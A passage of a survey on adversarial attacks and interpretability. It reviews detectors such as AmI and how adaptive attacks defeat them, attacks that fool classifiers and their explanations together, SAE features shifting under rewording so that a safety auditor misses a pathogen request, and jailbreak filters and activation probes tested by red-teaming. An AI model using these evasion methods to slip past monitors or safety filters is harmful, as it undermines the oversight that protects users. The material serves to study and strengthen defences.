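If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training ought to reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They train an SAE on a layer and calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. They then compute

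$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal, and $N$ is the number of neurons. They call $F$ the number of effective features, and count a layer as using superposition when $\psi$ is above 1.

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one feature takes 70 per cent and the other three take 10 per cent each, $F$ is about 2.6. With two neurons, $\psi$ is 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Rarely used features therefore add little to $F$. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 SAE features were active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600. In toy models, Bereska and colleagues could check the SAE-based measure against one calculated directly from the weights, and the two had a correlation of 0.94.

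They applied the measure to networks trained with PGD at several strengths. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60 per cent. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

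Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the abundance regime, the task is easy for a network of that size, so the network has room to add features that help it resist attack. In the scarcity regime, the task takes up most of the network's capacity, so the network has to drop features to become robust, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Some results do not fit these regimes well. In some networks, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them, and two-class networks sometimes had fewer effective features than three-class ones.

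Both regimes can occur within one network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half and increased it in the deepest layers by up to four times. The increase disappeared in a version a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers process fine detail, which an attacker can easily change, while later layers can safely add features that stand for whole objects.

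Gorton and Lewis studied the same architecture and concluded that robustness reduces superposition. The two results may be compatible, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and the same architecture could be in the scarcity regime on one dataset and the abundance regime on the other. The measures also differ, and neither $F$ nor the SAE's reconstruction error measures overlap directly. The formula for $F$ includes only the features' shares of activation, not the angles between their directions. If adversarial training made a network use its existing features more evenly, $F$ would rise even if the overlaps had not changed.

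Bereska and colleagues warn that $F$ depends on the quality of the SAE and is better for comparing networks than for counting features. Even so, their results make it doubtful that robust networks are easier to interpret simply because they have fewer features. They suggest that a robust network may instead replace shortcuts with richer features that make more sense to people, though they did not measure how interpretable the features were.

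### Which features a robust toy model drops

Adam Elimadi, an independent researcher, has followed up this work in two single-author preprints. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026), he proposed that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. In the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, the robust model dropped more features than the ordinary one at all four sparsity levels he used, which were between 0.78 and 0.90. He left out levels at which both kinds of model dropped most features or neither dropped any.

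To find out which features a robust model drops, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and labelled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labelled them non-robust. The robust model dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the ordinary model dropped none at sparsity levels of 0.88 and 0.90.

Much of this result follows from the feature amplitudes. Elimadi's attacker has an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input norm. At a sparsity of 0.90, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so the average norm is about 9.4 and the budget is about 0.94. An active weak feature has a value of at most 0.2. Typically about seven weak features are active, and erasing them all takes about half the budget, whereas the whole budget can reduce one strong feature by only a sixth.

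Storing the weak features also does little to reduce the loss, which is the squared error. A strong feature is 30 times larger than a weak one, so dropping it adds 900 times as much to the loss. Dropping all 70 weak features adds only about 8 per cent as much as dropping a single strong one. If the model had to save room, it would therefore drop the weak features first.

The ordinary model kept the 70 features at the two highest sparsity levels, which suggests that the attacks caused the robust model to drop them. However, Elimadi counts a feature as dropped only if its direction is shorter than 0.01, whereas a fully stored feature has a length of about 1. The ordinary model might therefore have stored some of the 70 very faintly, and they would still count as kept.

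The features also differ from the non-robust features of Ilyas's group, because the toy model has no labels for them to predict. Elimadi acknowledges that they only approximate non-robust features. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training discards features that an attacker can easily overwrite. To test the link with superposition, one could give all the features the same amplitude and make some easier to attack in another way, such as by increasing their overlap.

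### Circuits in a robust language model

A network with fewer features may be no easier to explain, because the remaining features might interact in more complicated ways. Elimadi (2026), in the September preprint of *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured circuit size directly. He further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, while the other had half its loss come from attacked text, in which ten steps of PGD had shifted the vector representing each token by up to a tenth of its typical length. An attacker who can only type words could not make most of these shifts.

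The attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by only 0.36. A standard test is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The ordinary model got 99.6 per cent right and the robust model 99.4 per cent, so differences between their circuits do not reflect a difference in ability on this task.

Elimadi trained matching SAEs on one layer of each model. The robust model's SAE had a 2.65 per cent lower reconstruction error. On the name task, 1,196 of its features were active at the relevant words, 26 per cent fewer than the ordinary model's 1,612. A measure that needs no SAE, based on how quickly the variation in the activations falls off across dimensions, also suggested that the robust model's activations were simpler.

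To find circuits, he treated each model as a graph of 32,491 connections between its components, and ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer. He kept the top $k$ and gave the rest the values they would have if the two names in the sentence were swapped. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

$$\frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{intact}) - Y(\text{swapped})},$$

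where $Y$ is the right name's lead over the wrong one. If the lead is 4 in the intact model and −4 with the names swapped, a circuit with a lead of 2.4 has a faithfulness of 6.4/8, or 80 per cent. The table gives the number of connections each model needed.

| Faithfulness (per cent) | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
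| 90 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95 | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For a nearly complete account, the robust model is much simpler than the ordinary one. At 95 per cent faithfulness, its circuit includes about 6 per cent of its connections, compared with about half for the ordinary model. For a rough account, the ordinary model is at least as simple, even though more of its SAE features are active.

The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, each about twice the one before. A figure of 16,000 means that 8,000 connections were too few, so at 95 per cent the ordinary model's circuit could be from 4 to 16 times the size of the robust one's. But he trained six robust models of different strengths, and every one needed fewer connections than the ordinary model at both 90 and 95 per cent. In a pair trained on a different collection of text, the ordinary model needed 4,000 connections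 and the robust one 1,000 at 90 per cent, and 8,000 and 2,000 at 95 per cent.

It is unclear why the ordinary model needs so many extra connections for the last few per cent. They could carry interference between unrelated features, which would fit the superposition hypothesis, or they could be backup routes to the same answer. Elimadi did not identify what they do. He also measured faithfulness on ordinary sentences, so the smaller circuit may not account for the robust model's behaviour under attack.

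The evidence covers one small model and one well-matched task. On a second task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, the robust model again needed fewer connections at 95 per cent (2,000 against 8,000). But it was noticeably worse at the task, and a weaker behaviour may need a smaller circuit. Even a circuit of 1,000 connections shows only which parts matter, and a researcher would still have to work out what they compute.

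## Defences built on explanations

Some defences compute an explanation for every input and use it to decide whether to trust the network's answer. For example, a face-recognition system might accept a match only if the neurons for eyes and noses support it. But because attackers choose the input, they can target the explanation as well as the answer. Designers can also use explanations to find a network's weak points before release. An attacker's input can't change those findings, though the findings may be wrong.

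### Attacks Meet Interpretability

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed AmI, a detector of adversarial attacks on face recognition, in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. In their example, a network identifies a slightly altered photograph of the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth look unchanged, so they reasoned that the network must be relying on something people can't recognise, and that checking for this should expose the attack.

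They began by looking for the neurons in VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, that respond to each facial attribute. For the nose, they pasted other people's noses onto a face and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. They also pasted the original nose onto other faces. A neuron tied to the nose should react when the nose changes and stay steady when only the rest of the face does. In each layer they kept the neurons $j$ for which

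$$\Delta_j^{\text{new nose}} > \text{median} \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_j^{\text{same nose}} \le \text{median},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in activation and the median is over the layer. They did this with ten photographs and called the resulting neurons witnesses. No layer had more than 19 witnesses for any attribute, although the layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons. A small classifier that saw only the witnesses could tell whether an attribute was present in 93.5 to 99 per cent of test images from the same collection.

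AmI then runs a second copy of the network with altered activations. If a witness has activation $v$, the copy replaces it with

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v,$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1.15 (a scaling factor here, not a perturbation budget), $\beta$ is 60, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations. A witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20 per cent. The copy also weakens other neurons whose activations are above the witnesses' average, by about 3 per cent at three standard deviations above it. In some layers, it also crops and stretches the activations of the non-witnesses. If the two networks name different people, AmI flags the image as adversarial.

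Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, with 100 images for each. On average, it detected 94 per cent of the adversarial images, and it wrongly flagged 9.91 per cent of ordinary photographs. An earlier detector, feature squeezing, detected 55 per cent and wrongly flagged 23.32 per cent. Even at AmI's lower rate, a website that receives a million ordinary photographs a day would have about 99,000 false alarms.

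It is unclear how much the facial attributes contributed. Weakening the other neurons without strengthening the witnesses still detected 89 per cent of attacks on average, with slightly fewer false positives. Leaving out the witnesses for the nose hardly affected detection but raised the false positive rate to 27 per cent. The witnesses therefore helped the copy keep its answers on ordinary faces, while much of the detection came from weakening nearly all the other neurons. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would test more directly whether the attributes mattered.

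### An attack that ignored the defence

All the attacks in that test targeted only the original network. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that AmI is not robust to them.

Carlini did not tailor his attack to how AmI works. He picked a wrong identity at random, changed the photograph so that the original network confidently classified it as that person, and checked whether AmI's altered copy of the network gave the same wrong answer. If it didn't, he tried again. This worked for every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts. He limited the change to any pixel value to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit. The paper on AmI states no threat model, and Carlini learned of the 0.01 limit privately from its authors.

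The result is more consistent with the published detection rate than it seems. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7 per cent. AmI would then catch about 97 per cent of attempts, close to what Tao and colleagues reported for attacks of this type. But an attacker with a copy of the system can discard the failures in private and submit only the image that works, so a high detection rate on a fixed set of attacks offers little protection. If the attacker had to make every attempt on the live system, it would typically raise about two dozen alarms before one succeeded.

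Carlini expected that an attack designed for AmI would be much more efficient, but he did not build one. It could minimise the loss on both networks at once:

$$L(f, x', t) + L(f_{\text{AmI}}, x', t),$$

where $t$ is the wrong identity and $f_{\text{AmI}}$ is the altered copy. There is no obvious reason why this should be hard. The copy has the same weights as the original, with moderate changes to its activations, so an image that fools one with high confidence has some chance of fooling the other.

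The argument for AmI rests on the mistaken assumption that if a nose looks the same to a person, the neurons that respond to noses will also behave the same. Their activations can change while the nose looks the same, because they are computed from the pixels that the attacker alters. Tao and colleagues gave reasonable evidence that their witness neurons respond to noses in ordinary photographs, but they did not test whether an attacker could control those neurons.

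### Retuning the detector

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, could not reproduce the original results using the published code with $\beta$ at 60. They matched the published figures only by varying $\beta$ between attacks, as the table shows. For the patch and glasses attacks, the target was either the first identity in the network's list or the one after the correct identity. BIM is a multi-step version of FGSM.

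| Attack | Published detection (per cent) | Detection with $\beta$ = 60 (per cent) | $\beta$ that matches the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity | 97 | 19 | 8 |
| Patch, next identity | 98 | 40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first identity | 85 | 36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next identity | 85 | 44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91 | 66 | 12 |
| BIM | 90 | 61 | 14 |

An operator can't adjust the detector in this way, because nobody knows in advance which attack will come.

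Ma and colleagues also defended AmI against Carlini. With $\beta$ lowered from 60 to 5, AmI caught the images that had previously evaded it. They objected that Carlini had considered only images on which both networks make the same mistake. But an attacker can choose to send those images, so this is a fair way to test a security claim.

The lower setting also has a serious drawback. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) reports results for 6,705 images made with Carlini's code. The original network still identified 5,385 of them correctly, but AmI flagged 4,948 of those, along with all 1,320 that the network got wrong. Because AmI flagged 93 per cent of all the images, its perfect detection rate is not very informative. With $\beta$ at 5, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by 60 per cent instead of 20, which probably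 distorts the copy so much that its output differs from the original's for almost every image. The 5,385 correctly identified images are failed attacks, not ordinary photographs, so the false positive rate on ordinary faces may be different.

Ma and Ye also found that the results depended on the operating system and the software framework. They did not design an attack for the retuned detector. Nobody has yet shown a setting at which AmI resists an adaptive attack and still accepts most ordinary faces.

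### Changing the explanation but not the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked a network's saliency maps and left its answers alone. They looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x), I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \;\; f(x+\delta) = f(x),$$

where $I$ is the map and $D$ measures how much it changes. The attack follows gradients as PGD does. However, the slope of a saliency map is zero almost everywhere in a network built from ReLUs, so they replaced each ReLU with a smooth curve while computing the attack. The resulting images also worked on the original network.

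By changing each pixel value in a photograph by at most 8 out of 255, researchers moved the area highlighted by the explanation map from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still answered "trailer truck". They also compared the 1,000 most important pixels before and after altering 512 ImageNet photographs. Even random noise left less than 30 per cent of those pixels in the top 1,000, and deliberate attacks were far more effective at displacing them. The exact pixels in a map are therefore unreliable even without an attacker. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients at many faded versions of the image, was the hardest to attack but was still vulnerable.

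Other explanations have the same weakness. Influence functions explain an answer by identifying the training images that affected it most. In a network that separates roses from sunflowers, only two of the five most influential images, on average, stayed in the top five after a change of 8 out of 255.

The gradient behind a saliency map can change quickly even where the network's answer does not. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so nobody can attack its map. If the network's score function is curved, a small input change $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker can choose many small pixel changes whose effects add up in this product, as FGSM does for the score. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most changes the map with the one that most changes the answer, and often found them nearly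 at right angles. A network that keeps its answer under attack may therefore still change its explanation.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency map correctly shows the network's sensitivity both before and after the perturbation, and that the sensitivity itself changes. Although accurate, the map is therefore a poor basis for an alarm.

### Fooling the classifier and the explanation together

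Some researchers had hoped that a wrong answer would at least come with a strange-looking map, which a person could notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that chooses both. It minimises

$$-\log f_t(x') + \lambda\,\|g(x') - m_t\|_2^2$$

within an L-infinity budget, where $f_t$ is the probability of the wrong class $t$, $g$ computes the map, and $m_t$ is the map that the attacker wants people to see. If $m_t$ is the map of the unaltered photograph, the picture gets a wrong label and a normal-looking explanation.

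Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to four kinds of explanation: gradients, maps built from the last convolutional layer, maps drawn by a separately trained network, and a method that searches for the parts of an image whose removal most affects the classifier's answer. The last is the hardest to attack because each map is the result of a search, so their attack on it alternates between updating the map and updating the image. All these attacks are white-box and designed for the explanation they target. Zhang and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded against all four kinds, including in a system that diagnoses skin cancer. They say this is partly because an explanation accounts for only part of what the classifier does.

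Boopathy's group, which trained networks to keep their saliency maps stable, argued that it is hard to change the label without changing the maps if one measures the change properly. For maps built from the last convolutional layer, this is easy to see. The map $m_c$ for class $c$ gives a value to each position, and these values add up to approximately the score $z_c$ of that class. Therefore

$$\sum_{i,j} \big|m_c(x')_{ij} - m_c(x)_{ij}\big| \;\ge\; |z_c(x') - z_c(x)|.$$

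Suppose the map for "dog" adds up to 10 and the map for "cat" to 6, and an attack swaps the two scores. Each map must then change by at least 4 in total.

Both claims can be true. Users normally see only the map for the predicted class. If the "cat" map after the attack looks like the "dog" map before it, they see the same head highlighted under a different label. Boopathy's group recommends a measure that compares the maps for both classes before and after the attack. A designer can make that comparison during training, when the unaltered image is available, but a running system receives only the altered image.

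Zhang and colleagues found that an image made to fool one kind of explanation often failed to fool another, and suggested using several together. An attacker who knows about the group could add a term to the loss for each explanation, so this defence would need its own adaptive test. Zhang and colleagues also trained explanation methods on attacked images, which made the methods more robust.

### Sparse features and reworded sentences

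Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same question for language models. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a safety auditor reads the most active SAE features for a request, which concern growing a pathogen. When the request is slightly reworded, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

Their rewording tests covered GPT-2 and four newer models. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording, the overlap is

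$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two sets of 20 features that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. If they share 5, the overlap is 5/35, or 0.14. The table gives the average over all layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the output of one part of the model from that part's input, instead of reproducing the activations it is given.

| Model | Tool | One synonym | Every earlier content word replaced | Whole sentence rephrased |
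|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

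Neither tool is consistently more stable. The SAE does much worse than the transcoder on GPT-2 and much better on Gemma 2.

Some of the instability may come from the models themselves, as with GPT-2, so it is hard to know how high these figures should be. Ladner and Althoff cite earlier work by Aaron Li's group, which found that small adversarial changes to the input can alter SAE features. That group reported that the language model itself was hardly affected, which is stronger evidence against the SAEs.

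The rewordings in the table come from a dictionary of synonyms or another language model, not from a search for the wording that would best hide a particular feature. The worst case could therefore be lower than the figures in the table. Such a search would be the relevant test for a filter that blocks requests when a "pathogen" feature is active.

### Attacks that researchers found by looking inside

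Explanations have worked better when researchers use them to find weaknesses. In *Activation Atlas* (2019), Carter and colleagues collected an image classifier's activations on a million pictures, averaged similar activations, and generated an image to represent each average. One of the images that the network associated with "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white leather resembles a shark's mouth. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the picture as a great white shark.

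*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examined CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found neurons that respond to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. This suggested that writing a word on an object might be enough to change how CLIP classifies it. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. Putting dollar signs over a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

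These attacks need no gradients and change the input far more than any small perturbation budget allows. They also test an explanation better than a plausible picture of a neuron does, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. But a few successful examples do not show how often such predictions fail, or how many other weaknesses the researchers missed.

Casper and colleagues made the search more systematic in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They adjusted the internal activations of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so that the attack would produce patches with recognisable features. They then guessed from the patches which association the network had learned, and tested the guess by pasting an ordinary photograph into another picture.

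None of these three studies proposes a defence, so there is none to test with an adaptive attack. A designer who learns that a written label can fool CLIP still has to find a remedy and test it like any other defence. Attackers can use the same tools. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability, along with false confidence from an incomplete or incorrect understanding.

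### Switching off attention heads

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) found and then repaired a weakness in two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to recognise toxic text. Each model has 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The researchers trained and tested each model separately on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

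They attacked the classifiers by using gradients to choose word replacements, and kept the texts on which the attack succeeded, so accuracy on these texts started close to zero. They then set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measured the effect. Switching off a single head in RoBERTa raised its accuracy on the attacked Jigsaw comments to 70.6 per cent. The result was almost the same when they chose the head using half the texts and tested it on the other half. Switching off two heads lowered accuracy on ordinary comments by only 0.6 points.

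Most of the gain from this seemingly simple and effective repair may come from making the classifier answer "non-toxic" more often. Of the 7,400 comments attacked, only 583 were toxic, and the attack on RoBERTa succeeded on 2,415. At least 1,832 of those successes, or 76 per cent, were harmless comments that the attack made RoBERTa label as toxic. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would get at least 76 per cent of these 2,415 altered comments right, which is better than RoBERTa did without the head. It would also get 92 per cent of the unaltered comments right.

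Furniturewala and Zubiaga's own experiments suggest that the head helps to detect toxic text. On ordinary comments, switching off the top two heads lowered performance by 1.7 points when 10 per cent of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90 per cent were. The small drop of 0.6 points thus depends on toxic comments being rare. Somebody who attacks a moderation system usually wants a toxic comment to pass as harmless, and removing a head that detects toxicity could make that easier.

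RoBERTa on ToxiGen is a fairer test, because about 45 per cent of the successfully attacked statements were toxic. Switching off two heads raised accuracy to 29.8 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for adversarial training and 58.9 per cent for adding attacked examples to the training data. In Llama Guard 2, a larger safety classifier, switching off one head recovered 37.3 points on ToxiGen, but any loss of performance on ordinary text was not measured.

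The experiment shows that the head affects the answer on attacked text, which is more than a saliency map can show, but it does not show that the attack depends on the head. Furniturewala and Zubiaga made all the attacked texts before switching anything off, and they report no attack on the repaired classifiers. An attacker could rerun the word-replacement search with the head removed and might find another way to change the answer. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had already passed some kind of adaptive test, and head suppression still needs to be tested this way.

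## Protecting language models with filters, probes and containment

The classifiers that Furniturewala and Zubiaga repaired could give only two answers, so a researcher could count their mistakes. Most language models now write free text, and some also send emails or run programs for their users. Attackers misuse them in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read.

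### Why text is harder to defend

Researchers made slow progress in defending against even small changes to images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem is worse for language models, because nobody has defined it precisely enough to measure progress.

An attacker who alters an image has to stay close to the original, because the right answer depends on it. With a language model, the attacker can write any prompt, because a forbidden answer is forbidden regardless of the prompt. Researchers therefore have no agreed limit on the attacker's changes within which to report robust accuracy. Adversarial training and certified defences are also harder to apply, since both start from a stated set of allowed changes.

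It is also hard to tell when an attack has succeeded, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A judge can also overrate a defence that resembles it. Suppose a judge misses a tenth of harmful answers, and a defence filters the model's output with a copy of that judge. The filter blocks every answer the judge would have counted as harmful, so the measured success rate is zero, but the missed tenth still gets through. Researchers also need to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. This is no easier, because no fixed set of test questions covers everything people want from a chatbot.

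Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks than they are with images. Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures than automated searches do. Testers therefore have no fast, strong attack to adapt to each new defence, and a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it is with images. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. The original evaluations of some published defences for language models overestimated their robustness.

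Rando and colleagues consider the argument that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain content in every context. They respond that the same knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to define what the model must avoid and to test whether it always does. They advise researchers who want scientific understanding to work on small, precisely defined problems, like the earlier one of resisting image changes within a pixel budget. Researchers who want to demonstrate a real danger may use less precise definitions, as long as they state that aim.

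### A filter outside the model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a filter for jailbreaks in early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it lets the model explain high-school chemistry but not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes thousands of questions and answers in each category. Further programs translate and reword them, and add attempts at jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on this text and on harmless text from contractors. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off when the score passes a threshold.

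If the developer's idea of a dangerous request changes, it can edit the constitution and generate new training data. People can read the rules to see what the classifiers are supposed to do, but not what they have actually learned, because each classifier is itself a language model.

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by red-teaming, which means paying people to attack a system and report what they find. They invited 405 people, set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all such questions. Universal jailbreaks worry them most because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to make such a weapon. They estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

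No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required similar detail, nobody answered more than six. One report had seemed to succeed, but an error in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

This early version refused far too many ordinary requests. A later one, based on a smaller model and limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 a day for a service with a million daily requests. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests, it refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, against 14 per cent without the classifiers. However, the thousands of hours of human testing were on the early version, not the later one with the acceptable refusal rate and running cost.

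### A probe inside the model

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with its question, since an answer can look harmless out of context. This took more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, a linear probe on the protected model replaces the smaller classifier.

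A language model computes activations for every token anyway, and the probe reuses them. If $a_t$ lists the activations from all layers at token $t$, the probe computes

$$z_t = w^\top a_t + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and a high score means "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token does not raise an alarm.

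The labels cause a difficulty, because each describes a whole conversation while the probe has to give a running verdict. Two conversations may begin identically and only one may turn harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50 per cent throughout the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

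where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A token with a score of −4 counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 2, so the probe can call the beginning harmless at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy weight, as it should, because one alarm cuts off the answer.

For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through roughly 1.4 per cent of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than that classifier did. The people who wrote the attacks had also not been trying to fool a probe.

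In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system gives the two scores almost equal weight. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic (per cent) |
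|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The large saving in compute is credible, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts are independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme had found none for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort.

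Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. Their version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, so the probe can't explain most of that drop.

### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Detecting these requests is hard because computer security defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

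Long prompts were the main obstacle. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If a harmful request of 500 tokens scores 4 per token and sits in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average is −0.997 and the probe misses the request. Taking only the highest score avoids this, but a very long harmless prompt then has many chances to produce one high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest. They trained this probe on short prompts only, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The table gives error rates in per cent.

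| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Automated red-team attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average score | 0.5 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Probe, highest score | 7.8 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Probe, best stretch of ten tokens | 1.2 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 0.2 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |

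In the main results of Kramár and colleagues, the chosen probe beats Flash Lite and comes slightly behind Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, although they say in places that their probes outperform language models. Sending Flash the 8 per cent of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide.

The weighted error makes the detectors look safer than they are. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in real traffic. This weighting is sensible for a company with millions of users, but a detector with a weighted error of 2.64 per cent can still miss 42.5 per cent of the automated red-team attacks. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

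Both teams' probes, like any probe, show that the activations contain certain information but not how the model uses it. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from such findings. Anthropic's probe was trained on another classifier's scores rather than the protected model's own behaviour, so it learned to predict those scores from the protected model's activations.

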